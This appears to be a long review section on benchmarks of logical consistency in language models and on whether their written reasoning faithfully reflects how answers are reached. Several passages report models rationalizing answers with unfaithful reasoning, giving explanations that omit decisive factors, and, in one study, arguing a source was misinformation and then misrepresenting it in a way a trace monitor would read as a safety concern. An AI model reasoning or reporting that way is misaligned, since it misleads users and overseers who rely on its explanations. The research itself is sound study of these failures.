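Evaluations differ in how they score a model that asks the user for clarification. IHEval lowers the score when a model asks which instruction to follow, because the instruction hierarchy already determines which one takes priority. Thota and colleagues give full credit for asking for clarification when a question lacks necessary information. Both policies are reasonable for their own cases, but to apply them a model must first decide whether its instructions conflict or are incomplete.

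It can be equally hard to tell a definition from a mistake. Thota and colleagues marked Claude wrong for rejecting the unusual description of a NAND gate, but marked models right for rejecting a false law of algebra. If the user meant to describe an ordinary NAND gate, Claude's correction was more helpful than accepting the description. A clearer prompt would specify that the unusual meaning applies only to this question.

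A test of whether a model declines a forbidden action also needs a control, because a model that never acts would break no rules. In the control version of Unfinished-Bench, which has no rule, gpt-oss-20b took the permitted action in only 63.9% of runs, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the job.

When instructions conflict, a model's reply rarely mentions it, so the user usually has to notice from the result that the model didn't follow one of them. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that acknowledged a conflict or hedged the answer, and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. The search could have missed unusual phrasing, and it left out replies that followed neither instruction, some of which may have been requests for clarification.

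## Experiments that ask the same logical question in several forms

Experiments on logical consistency use question families, each made up of a base question and its logical rewordings. Because logic determines how the answers should relate, researchers can check whether a model is consistent without knowing the correct answers. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Is the shop open?" should answer "no" to "Is the shop not open?". Ordinary paraphrases only show that a model is sensitive to wording, but logical rewordings can also show which logical operation, such as negation, it handles poorly.

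| Relation | Example | Answers that fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is the shop open? / Is the shop not open? | One "yes" and one "no" |
| Double negation | Is the shop open? / Is it false that the shop is not open? | The same answer |
| Contraposition | Is every robin a bird? / Is everything that isn't a bird also not a robin? | The same answer |
| Transitivity | Is Ana taller than Ben? / Is Ben taller than Cy? / Is Ana taller than Cy? | If the first two are "yes", so is the third |
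| Mutual exclusivity | Is Lima in Peru? / Is Lima in Chile? | At most one "yes" |
| De Morgan's laws | Is it false that the shop sells tea or coffee? / Does the shop sell neither tea nor coffee? | The same answer |
| Quantifier rewriting | Are all the seats taken? / Is there no seat that isn't taken? | The same answer |

Contraposition swaps the two halves of a rule and negates both, so "every robin is a bird" becomes "anything that isn't a bird isn't a robin." Swapping without negating changes the meaning, because it gives "every bird is a robin." Two mutually exclusive statements can both be false, so a model that denies Lima is in Peru and also denies it is in a second country is wrong about Peru but doesn't contradict itself.

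### Early checks

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks for tasks whose correct answers are unknown. GPT-4, for example, predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which can't happen because a record changes only when someone beats it. Another model, used to make bail decisions, granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Paleka and colleagues later found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

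In the same year, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't use the fact in the other direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. This is often a gap in recall and not a contradiction, because a model that answers "I don't know" hasn't denied anything. Models also have much less trouble when the fact is in the prompt. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text.

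### One question in five versions

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested several of these relations on newer models. Their benchmark, CRTBench (July 2026), has 1,750 questions in 350 families, each with a base question and four reformulations. The families are split evenly among seven categories, such as syllogisms, nested negation and conditional fallacies. Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand. Models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined".

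In one family, every version includes the fact that it is raining. The rest changes as follows:

| Version | Rule | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contraposition | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | As in the base | Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet? | Yes |
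| Negation | As in the base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
| Passive voice | As in the base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

The base question takes one step, from the rain to the wet ground. With the contraposed rule, a model has to reason that if the ground were dry, it wouldn't be raining, but it is raining, so the ground is wet. The passive version is a control that changes the grammar but not the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all five questions correctly. If it answered "Cannot be determined" to the contraposed version and got the other four right, it would fail despite 80% accuracy.

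Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. All the models they tested are older than the strongest models available in December 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini date from 2025.

| Model | Base accuracy | Families passed | Passive voice | Negation | Quantifier rewriting | Double negation | Contraposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
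| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 99.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 95.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 94.0% | 96.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 94.3% | 98.6% | 83.1% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

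Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% on De Morgan's laws, which the table omits, and every other model scored 100%. GPT-5.4-mini had by far the largest gap between base accuracy and families passed, and most of its failures came from contraposition and double negation. The results for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are too close to rank, given a margin of error of three or four points.

The names of the transformations cover a variety of changes. In a family about whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" question is whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, although it contains no rule to contrapose. In a family about dogs, the "negation flip" changes "Is this animal necessarily a dog?" to "Can we rule out that this animal is a dog?", and the correct answer to both is "No".

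Double-negated questions are also ambiguous in English. People who ask "Is it not the case that the shop is open?" usually expect the listener to agree that the shop is open. By the same convention, someone who asks "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?" expects agreement that the ground is dry, and "No" means that it is wet. Gu and Chen's capital letters encourage the literal reading, under which the correct answer is "Yes", but some of the recorded failures may be correct under the conventional reading.

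### What high reasoning changed

Changing GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning setting from off to high raised its share of families passed from 60.3% to 85.4%. Telling it to think step by step, with the setting still off, raised the share only to 61.7%, an increase within the margin of error.

GPT-5.4 passed 303 families with reasoning off and 303 with it on high, but not in the same categories:

| Category | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
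|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "none") | 92% | 20% |

The other three categories did not change. Without the quantifier families, reasoning would have raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

### What the family score measures

Small error rates compound here too. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each of the five questions correctly would get all five right 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. GPT-5.4-mini answered roughly 90% of all the questions correctly, and its pass rate was close to 59%. Multiplying its separate rates for the transformations in each family also gives about 60%. Its errors therefore did not cluster in certain families, unlike the errors in most of the experiments on multiple constraints.

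GPT-5.4-mini found the reformulations harder than the base question, especially contraposition, and compounding doesn't explain that. If every reformulation had been as easy as the base question, the model would have passed about 0.989^5, or 95%, of the families instead of 60%.

The score also counts a consistent error as an inconsistency. A model that classified cats as reptiles and answered all five questions accordingly would fail the family, even though its answers agree with each other. This hardly affects GPT-5.4-mini's score, because the model failed 139 families but got the base question wrong in only four. In nearly all of the failed families, it must have answered the base question correctly and contradicted that answer on another version.

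Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, compare a model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key. They write the premises of a logic problem as formulas, transform a formula by a law such as contraposition, and translate the result back into English. In one pair, a model correctly answered "Unknown" to a question about social media apps, but answered "No" when one premise was replaced with an equivalent one. Across 3,091 such pairs, six models were often inconsistent, particularly when the transformation affected the conclusion or the symbols in the formulas. Worked examples in the prompt helped only partly.

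Another solution is to count only the questions that a model gets right in their original form. *FormInv* (2026) does this for mathematical theorems, with about six rewordings of each. Nine models all judged the same 43 theorems correctly in their original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 then changed its answer on 41.9% of them after a rewording, and DeepSeek V3 on 4.7%. Accuracy on the original theorems can't explain this difference, because both models got all 43 right. The percentages correspond to 18 theorems and two, so a theorem appears to count if any of its rewordings changes the answer. The rate would therefore still rise with more rewordings, and a chance of only about 9% per rewording could produce 41.9% over six.

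The rewordings can also be wrong. *FormInv* found that 47% of one type of automatically generated rewording changed the meaning of the theorem. In an older benchmark, MathCheck, removing four faulty rewordings from 129 groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. The check for faulty rewordings flags those that most models fail after passing the original. A correct but difficult rewording could also be flagged, so someone still has to read the flagged cases.

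### When "Cannot be determined" may be right

With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of CRTBench's 250 quantifier questions, compared with five when reasoning was off. Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong and attributed them to excessive caution. These were the model's only errors in the category.

Some of these answers could be correct in modern logic. Suppose a model is told that all of Dana's children are asleep and asked whether some of them are asleep. In traditional logic, as in ordinary conversation, "all of Dana's children" implies that Dana has children, so the answer is "Yes". Modern logic drops this assumption, which philosophers call existential import. The statement is then true even if Dana has no children, because she then has no child who is awake. The answer therefore cannot be determined.

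Gu and Chen describe the inferences that GPT-5.4 did not make as valid ones involving "all" and "some", which fits this explanation. But they don't print any questions from this category, so readers can't tell whether their labels assume existential import.

Even if they do, that can't explain every failure. GPT-5.4 abstained on 24 of the 50 base questions and on 38 of their double negations, though adding two negations doesn't change the correct answer in either kind of logic. So in at least 14 families the model gave a definite answer to the base question but abstained on its double negation, and those families would fail under any labels.

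### Formal and everyday readings of "if"

The word "if" also means different things in logic and in conversation. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Any conditional with a false first half is therefore true, including "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside." In conversation, people expect the two halves to be related, and most would reject that sentence. Mathematicians and programmers have good reason to prefer the formal reading, since it makes the truth of a conditional depend only on the truth of its parts, but philosophers have equally good reason to doubt that it captures what people mean.

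*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the formal-logic or the everyday reading of an argument. Its benchmark (October 2026) has 200 items in ten patterns. In six patterns, the two readings disagree on whether a conclusion follows. The last two columns show how often models gave the everyday answer. The four reasoning models were given no special instruction, and the three non-reasoning models were told to work step by step.

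| Premise | Conclusion | Follows formally? | Follows in everyday use? | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 is not 5 | If 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside | Yes | No | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| You must tell the truth | You must tell the truth or lie | Yes | No | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| You may have cake or fruit | You may have cake | No | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% |
| It might be raining or snowing | It might be raining | No | Yes | 58.8% | 96.7% |
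| You may take the train | You may also not take the train | No | Yes | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| It might be raining | It might not be raining | No | Yes | 2.5% | 41.7% |

The reasoning models answered every item correctly on the patterns where the two readings agree. They evidently have no difficulty with the logic and lean toward the formal reading when the two differ. Ozeki and colleagues see this preference as a limitation of how developers train these models. That conclusion depends on the everyday answers being right, but the study took its everyday labels from the literature in logic and linguistics and did not survey people on the individual items.

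Telling the models which reading to use made a large difference, but the instruction to use formal logic worked more reliably than the instruction to use an everyday interpretation. Without either instruction, gpt-oss-120b gave the formal answer to 83.9% of the disputed items. This rose to 97.2% when the prompt asked for strict formal logic, and was still 47.8% when it asked for an everyday interpretation. The formal instruction raised the share of formal answers from the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 30B from 32.2% to 97.5%.

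Specifying formal logic in a consistency test's prompt can therefore settle most of these disputes. CRTBench prompts the model to act as a logical reasoning assistant but doesn't specify which logic to use. If high reasoning also pushes GPT-5.4 toward formal readings, that could explain some of its abstentions on quantifiers. A model can consistently use either reading, but switching between them from one version of a question to the next is still inconsistent.

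### Answers to questions with "not" in them

In CRTBench, negating a question caused few failures, because the model only had to change "yes" to "no". Negated open questions are harder, because a model that answers "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" has to find a different answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, turned questions from six existing benchmarks into such pairs. Some questions were about facts, some required reasoning over several facts, and some were about images. The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The researchers considered only the questions a model had answered correctly without the negation, and measured how often adding the negation changed the model's answer.

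| Model | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |

Of two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Results varied widely between the source benchmarks, from 34.9% to 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. When models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

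When asked a negated question, the six open-weight models repeated the answer to the original question more often if that answer had a higher probability. For example, a model that gave "Madrid" a higher probability as the capital of Spain would be more likely to say "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital. Models also had favorite answers to negated questions. A model whose favorite for capitals is "Paris" would be correct when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when asked the same about France.

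The test questions are unusual, which may inflate the failure rate. People rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, because almost anything would be a correct answer. A model might reasonably treat "not" as a slip and answer the question the user probably meant. Yoon, Lim and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but an unambiguous question can still look like a mistake. The result is better evidence of how models handle odd requests than of how often they would contradict themselves about the capital of Spain.

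### Consistency in next-word probabilities

All of these tests compare written answers. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. Its test suite, ProbCT (September 2026), covers 12 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. These models had only their initial training on text and were not trained to follow instructions.

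A consistent model that treats "dog" as a plausible next word after "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". A word's raw probability is a poor measure of plausibility, because the total is divided among all the plausible words and each may get only a small share. Richardson and colleagues therefore adjusted the probabilities upward according to how many plausible continuations there were. This raised the probability of "airplane" after "A computer is not an" from 0.0055 to 0.58, while its probability after "A computer is an" stayed near zero, at 0.001.

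They then calculated the probability that a logical rule holds, treating the predictions as independent. For negation, exactly one of two completions should be plausible. If their adjusted probabilities are *p* and *q*, the rule holds with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 after "A Golden Retriever is a" and 0.6 after "A Golden Retriever is not a". The rule that "dog" should complete exactly one of the two sentences then holds with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The model fails this example because 0.42 is below the 0.5 that two coin flips would achieve. A model passes only if one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below.

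The table shows the share of examples on which the smallest and largest model of each family did better than coin flips.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusive categories | Exclusive places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
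| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

The low scores for mutually exclusive places, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", are partly due to ProbCT's strict scoring. ProbCT requires exactly one of the two statements to be plausible, while mutual exclusivity only forbids accepting both. A model therefore fails if it gives both countries a low probability, perhaps because it gives other continuations of the sentence a higher one.

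Larger models did worse on transitivity and implication, and the scoring helps to explain why. A model fails an implication when it judges the specific statement plausible but not the general one. If it judges them plausible with probabilities *p* and *q*, it fails with probability *p*(1 − *q*), so random answers fail 25% of the time. A model that gives "A Golden Retriever is a dog" 0.9 and "A Golden Retriever is a mammal" 0.7 rates both as likely but fails 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. A model that gives each of them 0.4 fails 24% of the time, which is better than chance. Knowing the specific fact better can therefore lower a model's score. In the smallest Gemma model, the average probability of the general statement was 0.17 higher than that of the specific one, while in the largest it was 0.24 lower. People also write the "dog" sentence more often than the "mammal" one,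 and larger models may have learned that habit better.

Richardson and colleagues likewise warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The negation results are harder to dismiss because scores stayed around 20% at every size. But these results apply only to small models without instruction training, so they are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would answer.

### Premises that contradict each other

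In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) put a contradiction in the prompt to see whether models would notice it, whereas in the tests so far any contradiction comes from the model. They tested 16 open-weight models (November 2026), of which seven were ordinary instruction-tuned models and nine were reasoning models.

Each problem uses invented names for statements, written here as letters. Five rules form a chain from A to F: if A then B, if B then C, and so on. The prompt also includes at least one irrelevant rule and states that A is true and C is false. These premises conflict, because A and the first two rules imply C. Models had to answer whether F is true with "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

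Six of the seven instruction-tuned models never gave that answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. These seven models usually followed the chain and answered "True". The reasoning models gave that answer in 7.5% of trials (Gemma 4 12B) to 72.5% (gpt-oss-20b and a small DeepSeek model). Chain length doesn't explain the failures, because all seven instruction-tuned models still made no errors at 128 steps when the chain had no contradiction.

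The position of the false statement affected the models differently. Four of the five small reasoning models with usable results did better when it came at the end, near the question, but two of the three larger ones did better when it came at the start. With 20 trials for each position, some of these differences may be due to chance.

Counting "Indeterminate" as the correct answer when premises conflict is a convention of this test, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so both "True" and "False" follow. The prompt never told the models to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting premises, and a model that noticed the conflict had no other way to report it in its final answer. A score of zero means that a model didn't treat the contradiction as a reason to abstain, but it may still have been able to find it. Asking these models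 directly whether the premises conflict, as Kariyappa and Suh did with conflicting instructions, would show whether they can.

### Proof steps that a model later rejects

A model can also accept an inference in one task and reject it in another. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026), Arkoudas and Batzoglou found many such cases in a benchmark called ProofGrid. They asked models to write 300 proofs in a simple logical notation, and a program checked every step.

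In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". This is a mistake, because A16 alone could be true. When asked separately whether A15 follows, GPT-5.2 answered that it doesn't and gave that counterexample. Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "if A4, then A10", which is like concluding that an animal is a dog because it is a mammal. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rejected its own step when asked about it separately.

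Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with the nine best models, taking one wrong step from each proof that contained a logical error. The models rejected all 928 steps.

| Model | Proofs with a step the model later rejected | Share of the 300 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% |
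| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% |
| o3 | 79 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% |

All of the selected steps were wrong, so a model that rejected every step would get the same perfect record. But the models also gave valid counterexamples, which they couldn't have done by rejecting steps blindly. They rated the difficulty of the errors between 1.15 and 1.74 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

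GPT-5.2 contradicted its own judgments in 58 of 300 proofs, or 19%. The paper also reports a stability index, and interprets GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance of such a contradiction. But the index's values are not probabilities, because it uses a logarithm that gives more weight to small amounts of inconsistency. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs. The paper states that most of the models did, because it misinterprets the index in the same way.

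Some of the wrong steps may be copying errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's derivation of A4, for example, would have been valid if it had cited the preceding premise instead. Copying doesn't explain the other errors, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute to the demands of writing a whole proof. The models had to keep track of many premises and earlier results while choosing each step, whereas the separate question contained only the few relevant formulas. By a conservative estimate, between 1% and 4% of the lines in the models' proofs had a logical error, and one error is enough to invalidate a proof.

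Checking a complete proof is also harder than checking one step. In another ProofGrid task, the researchers planted one error in each of 53 correct proofs and asked models to find it. The same nine models found between 52% and 91% of the errors. GPT-5.2, which had rejected all 58 of its own wrong steps when shown each one alone, found 64%.

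## Comparisons of a model's written reasoning with its answer and its instructions

When a model breaks an instruction or contradicts itself, its reasoning trace may not record the cause, because the trace is also output. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) point out in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* that a correct answer doesn't show that the model relied on the steps it wrote.

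Researchers cannot see that process by reading, so they look for behavior that a faithful trace would rule out. They do this in several ways:

- They compare a trace with its answer. If the trace settles on six and the answer is seven, something other than the written conclusion decided the answer.
- They compare traces that lead to opposite answers. If the same argument comes before a "yes" and a "no", it doesn't explain the choice.
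- They delete, shorten or replace the trace and have the model answer from what is left. If the answer stays the same, the model could have reached it without the missing text.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair is "yes". The questions compare dates, ages, sizes and locations, mostly of obscure people, works and places. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step each time.

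In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, typically on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In many of those attempts, its written reasoning did not compare hemispheres and instead included the claim that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

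A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Across all questions of the same kind, the model had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. Most random mistakes would fail at least one of these conditions.

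| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (initial training only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
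| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

Reasoning mode nearly eliminated these pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but part of the drop probably came from the model declining to answer. With 1,024 reasoning tokens, it gave no clear answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with 64,000 tokens.

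The rates near the bottom of the table may not measure unfaithfulness. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of the pairs and judged 2.0% of them ambiguous, which is higher than the rate in nine of the 16 rows. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually answered that Mérida in Venezuela is smaller than Pavlohrad in Ukraine and also that Pavlohrad is smaller than Mérida. Published figures for Mérida's area range from 27 to 59 square kilometers. A model that picks whichever figure supports a "yes" is still inconsistent, but it may not have made up a fact. Rates in earlier versions of the dataset were between 3.2% and 19.6%, before stricter filtering of ambiguous questions lowered them.

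Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pairs as rationalization, in which the model leans toward an answer and then writes reasons for it. Alternatively, the order of the names may change which facts a model recalls. Typically, in about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model gave different facts for the two questions but used the same kind of argument, so different recall could explain those pairs. Different recall can't explain the roughly 18% in which the model kept its facts and changed its argument.

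These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and no one is known to have repeated the test on models from 2026. Arcuschin and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-judge some of the old responses, and the rates barely changed.

The same study found traces that reach a correct answer through a step that doesn't justify it. One problem from the Putnam mathematics competition asks for which *n* the equation 2*a*^*n* + 3*b*^*n* = 4*c*^*n* has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, and then claimed a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. When the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 such steps from their own solutions, the models classified them as illogical. Newer models later rejected their own proof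 steps in a similar way in ProofGrid.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) examined whether a model's reasoning changes when its answer does. The study gave eight models factual questions and a document containing a wrong answer. In one version, the user presented the document as a source that contradicted the model's earlier answer. In another, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer in one version and rejected it in the other.

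Software then rated how similar the two pieces of reasoning were, with 1 meaning essentially identical. Reasoning that led to opposite answers averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when both answers were the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. In one version it then allowed that another man of that name might be a politician, as the document claimed, while in the other it rejected the claim.

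This is weaker evidence against the reasoning than it seems, because such software will rate two texts about the same astronomer as similar even if one sentence reverses the conclusion. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before the comparison, so that differences in framing wouldn't count. But the model had to decide whether to trust the document, and those phrases may have stated its reason.

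GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer, although this result is based on 12 cases. Jeripity Venkata read five of them. GPT-4o stated specific facts, such as a birthplace, when the user presented the document as a source, and wrote that it lacked specific knowledge when the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata counts this difference in GPT-4o's favor, although the change of prompt may explain part of it. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, treat facts that change between versions of a question as a sign of rationalization. Whether the reasoning changes or stays similar does not, by itself, show what caused an answer.

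Three of the models returned a separate reasoning trace. Their traces differed more between opposite answers than the explanations in their replies did, mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jeripity Venkata also cites a 2026 study by Yüksel and colleagues of hints planted in prompts. Models acknowledged the influential hints 87.5% of the time in their reasoning traces, but only 28.6% of the time in their final replies. A trace may therefore be a better guide than the explanation a user sees, even if it is incomplete.

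### Answers formed before the reasoning

In an early experiment, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer no longer changes after the second of ten sentences, the model had probably reached it before writing the other eight. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. It can still be honest, just as a person who already knows an answer can explain it correctly.

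Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the model's answer before it had written any reasoning. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, all from 2024 and with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions with two options. The tasks were to spot anachronisms, judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible or a social action is acceptable, and decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

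A simple statistical test, called a probe, predicted the final answer from the numbers inside the network just before the reasoning began. Its score was how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. The models apparently worked out more of those answers while writing their reasoning.

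An accurate prediction could rely on a feature of the question that is merely correlated with the answer. To test for this, Cox and colleagues shifted the model's internal numbers toward the opposite answer as it wrote. This changed the answer more often than equally large shifts in random directions did. In one case, the model switched from "no" to "yes" and justified the new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

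They also deleted or replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers for each model and task. When they replaced it with three dots, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. So these models could usually reach the same answer without the written reasoning, but inserted reasoning could still change their answer.

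These results may not carry over to the long traces of current reasoning models. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, pushing toward the opposite answer seldom worked. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may have no answer until it has written several steps. An unchanged answer also does not prove that the trace is misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions where they started with a strong belief, but their reasoning was more often unfaithful where the belief was weak.

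*DERELAB* (2026) tested for the same habit by changing the order of two questions. One asks whether a conclusion still holds after new information arrives, and the other asks whether the information strengthens or weakens it. A model that answers the second question well only after answering the first may be fitting its explanation to its earlier answer. Some of the six models, which included four versions of Gemma 4 or similar small open-weight models, got worse when the explanation came first. At least one had the opposite problem. After answering that the conclusion still held, it had trouble identifying that the information weakened it.

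### Stated reasons in newer models

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed details of a decision about deploying a system and checked whether explanations from GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the change. The explanations omitted some changes that strongly affected the decision and emphasized some factors that had little influence. In the first stage, between 92% and 100% of the explanations appealed to expected value, so the appeal did not distinguish models that behaved differently.

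Traces can still help explain why a model broke an instruction. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to represent a source faithfully, even if they had been trained to disagree with it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces on sources it had been trained to disagree with, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. In Kariyappa and Suh's terms, this is a failure of resolution, because the model found the instruction but prioritized something else. A monitor that read the trace without the instruction would see only what looked like a sensible safety concern. When a trace argued for representing the source faithfully, the model almost always did so.

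### Contradictions inside one response

A final answer can also contradict itself, whatever the trace contains. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens in 25 models that answer questions about images, with thinking on and off (July 2026). Under the rules described earlier, their judge had to point to both of the conflicting passages. The written criteria give four forms:

- two different final answers, such as identifying a bronze vessel first as one type and then as another;
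- incompatible descriptions of one object, such as calling a sliding block horizontal and later vertical;
- two values for one quantity, such as placing a point at (2, 3) and then at (3, 2);
- a result that conflicts with the final answer, such as finding that a route must pass through points 8 and 9 and then listing a route without them.

Over all models and both modes, the judge found a contradiction in 2.74% of responses.

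| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
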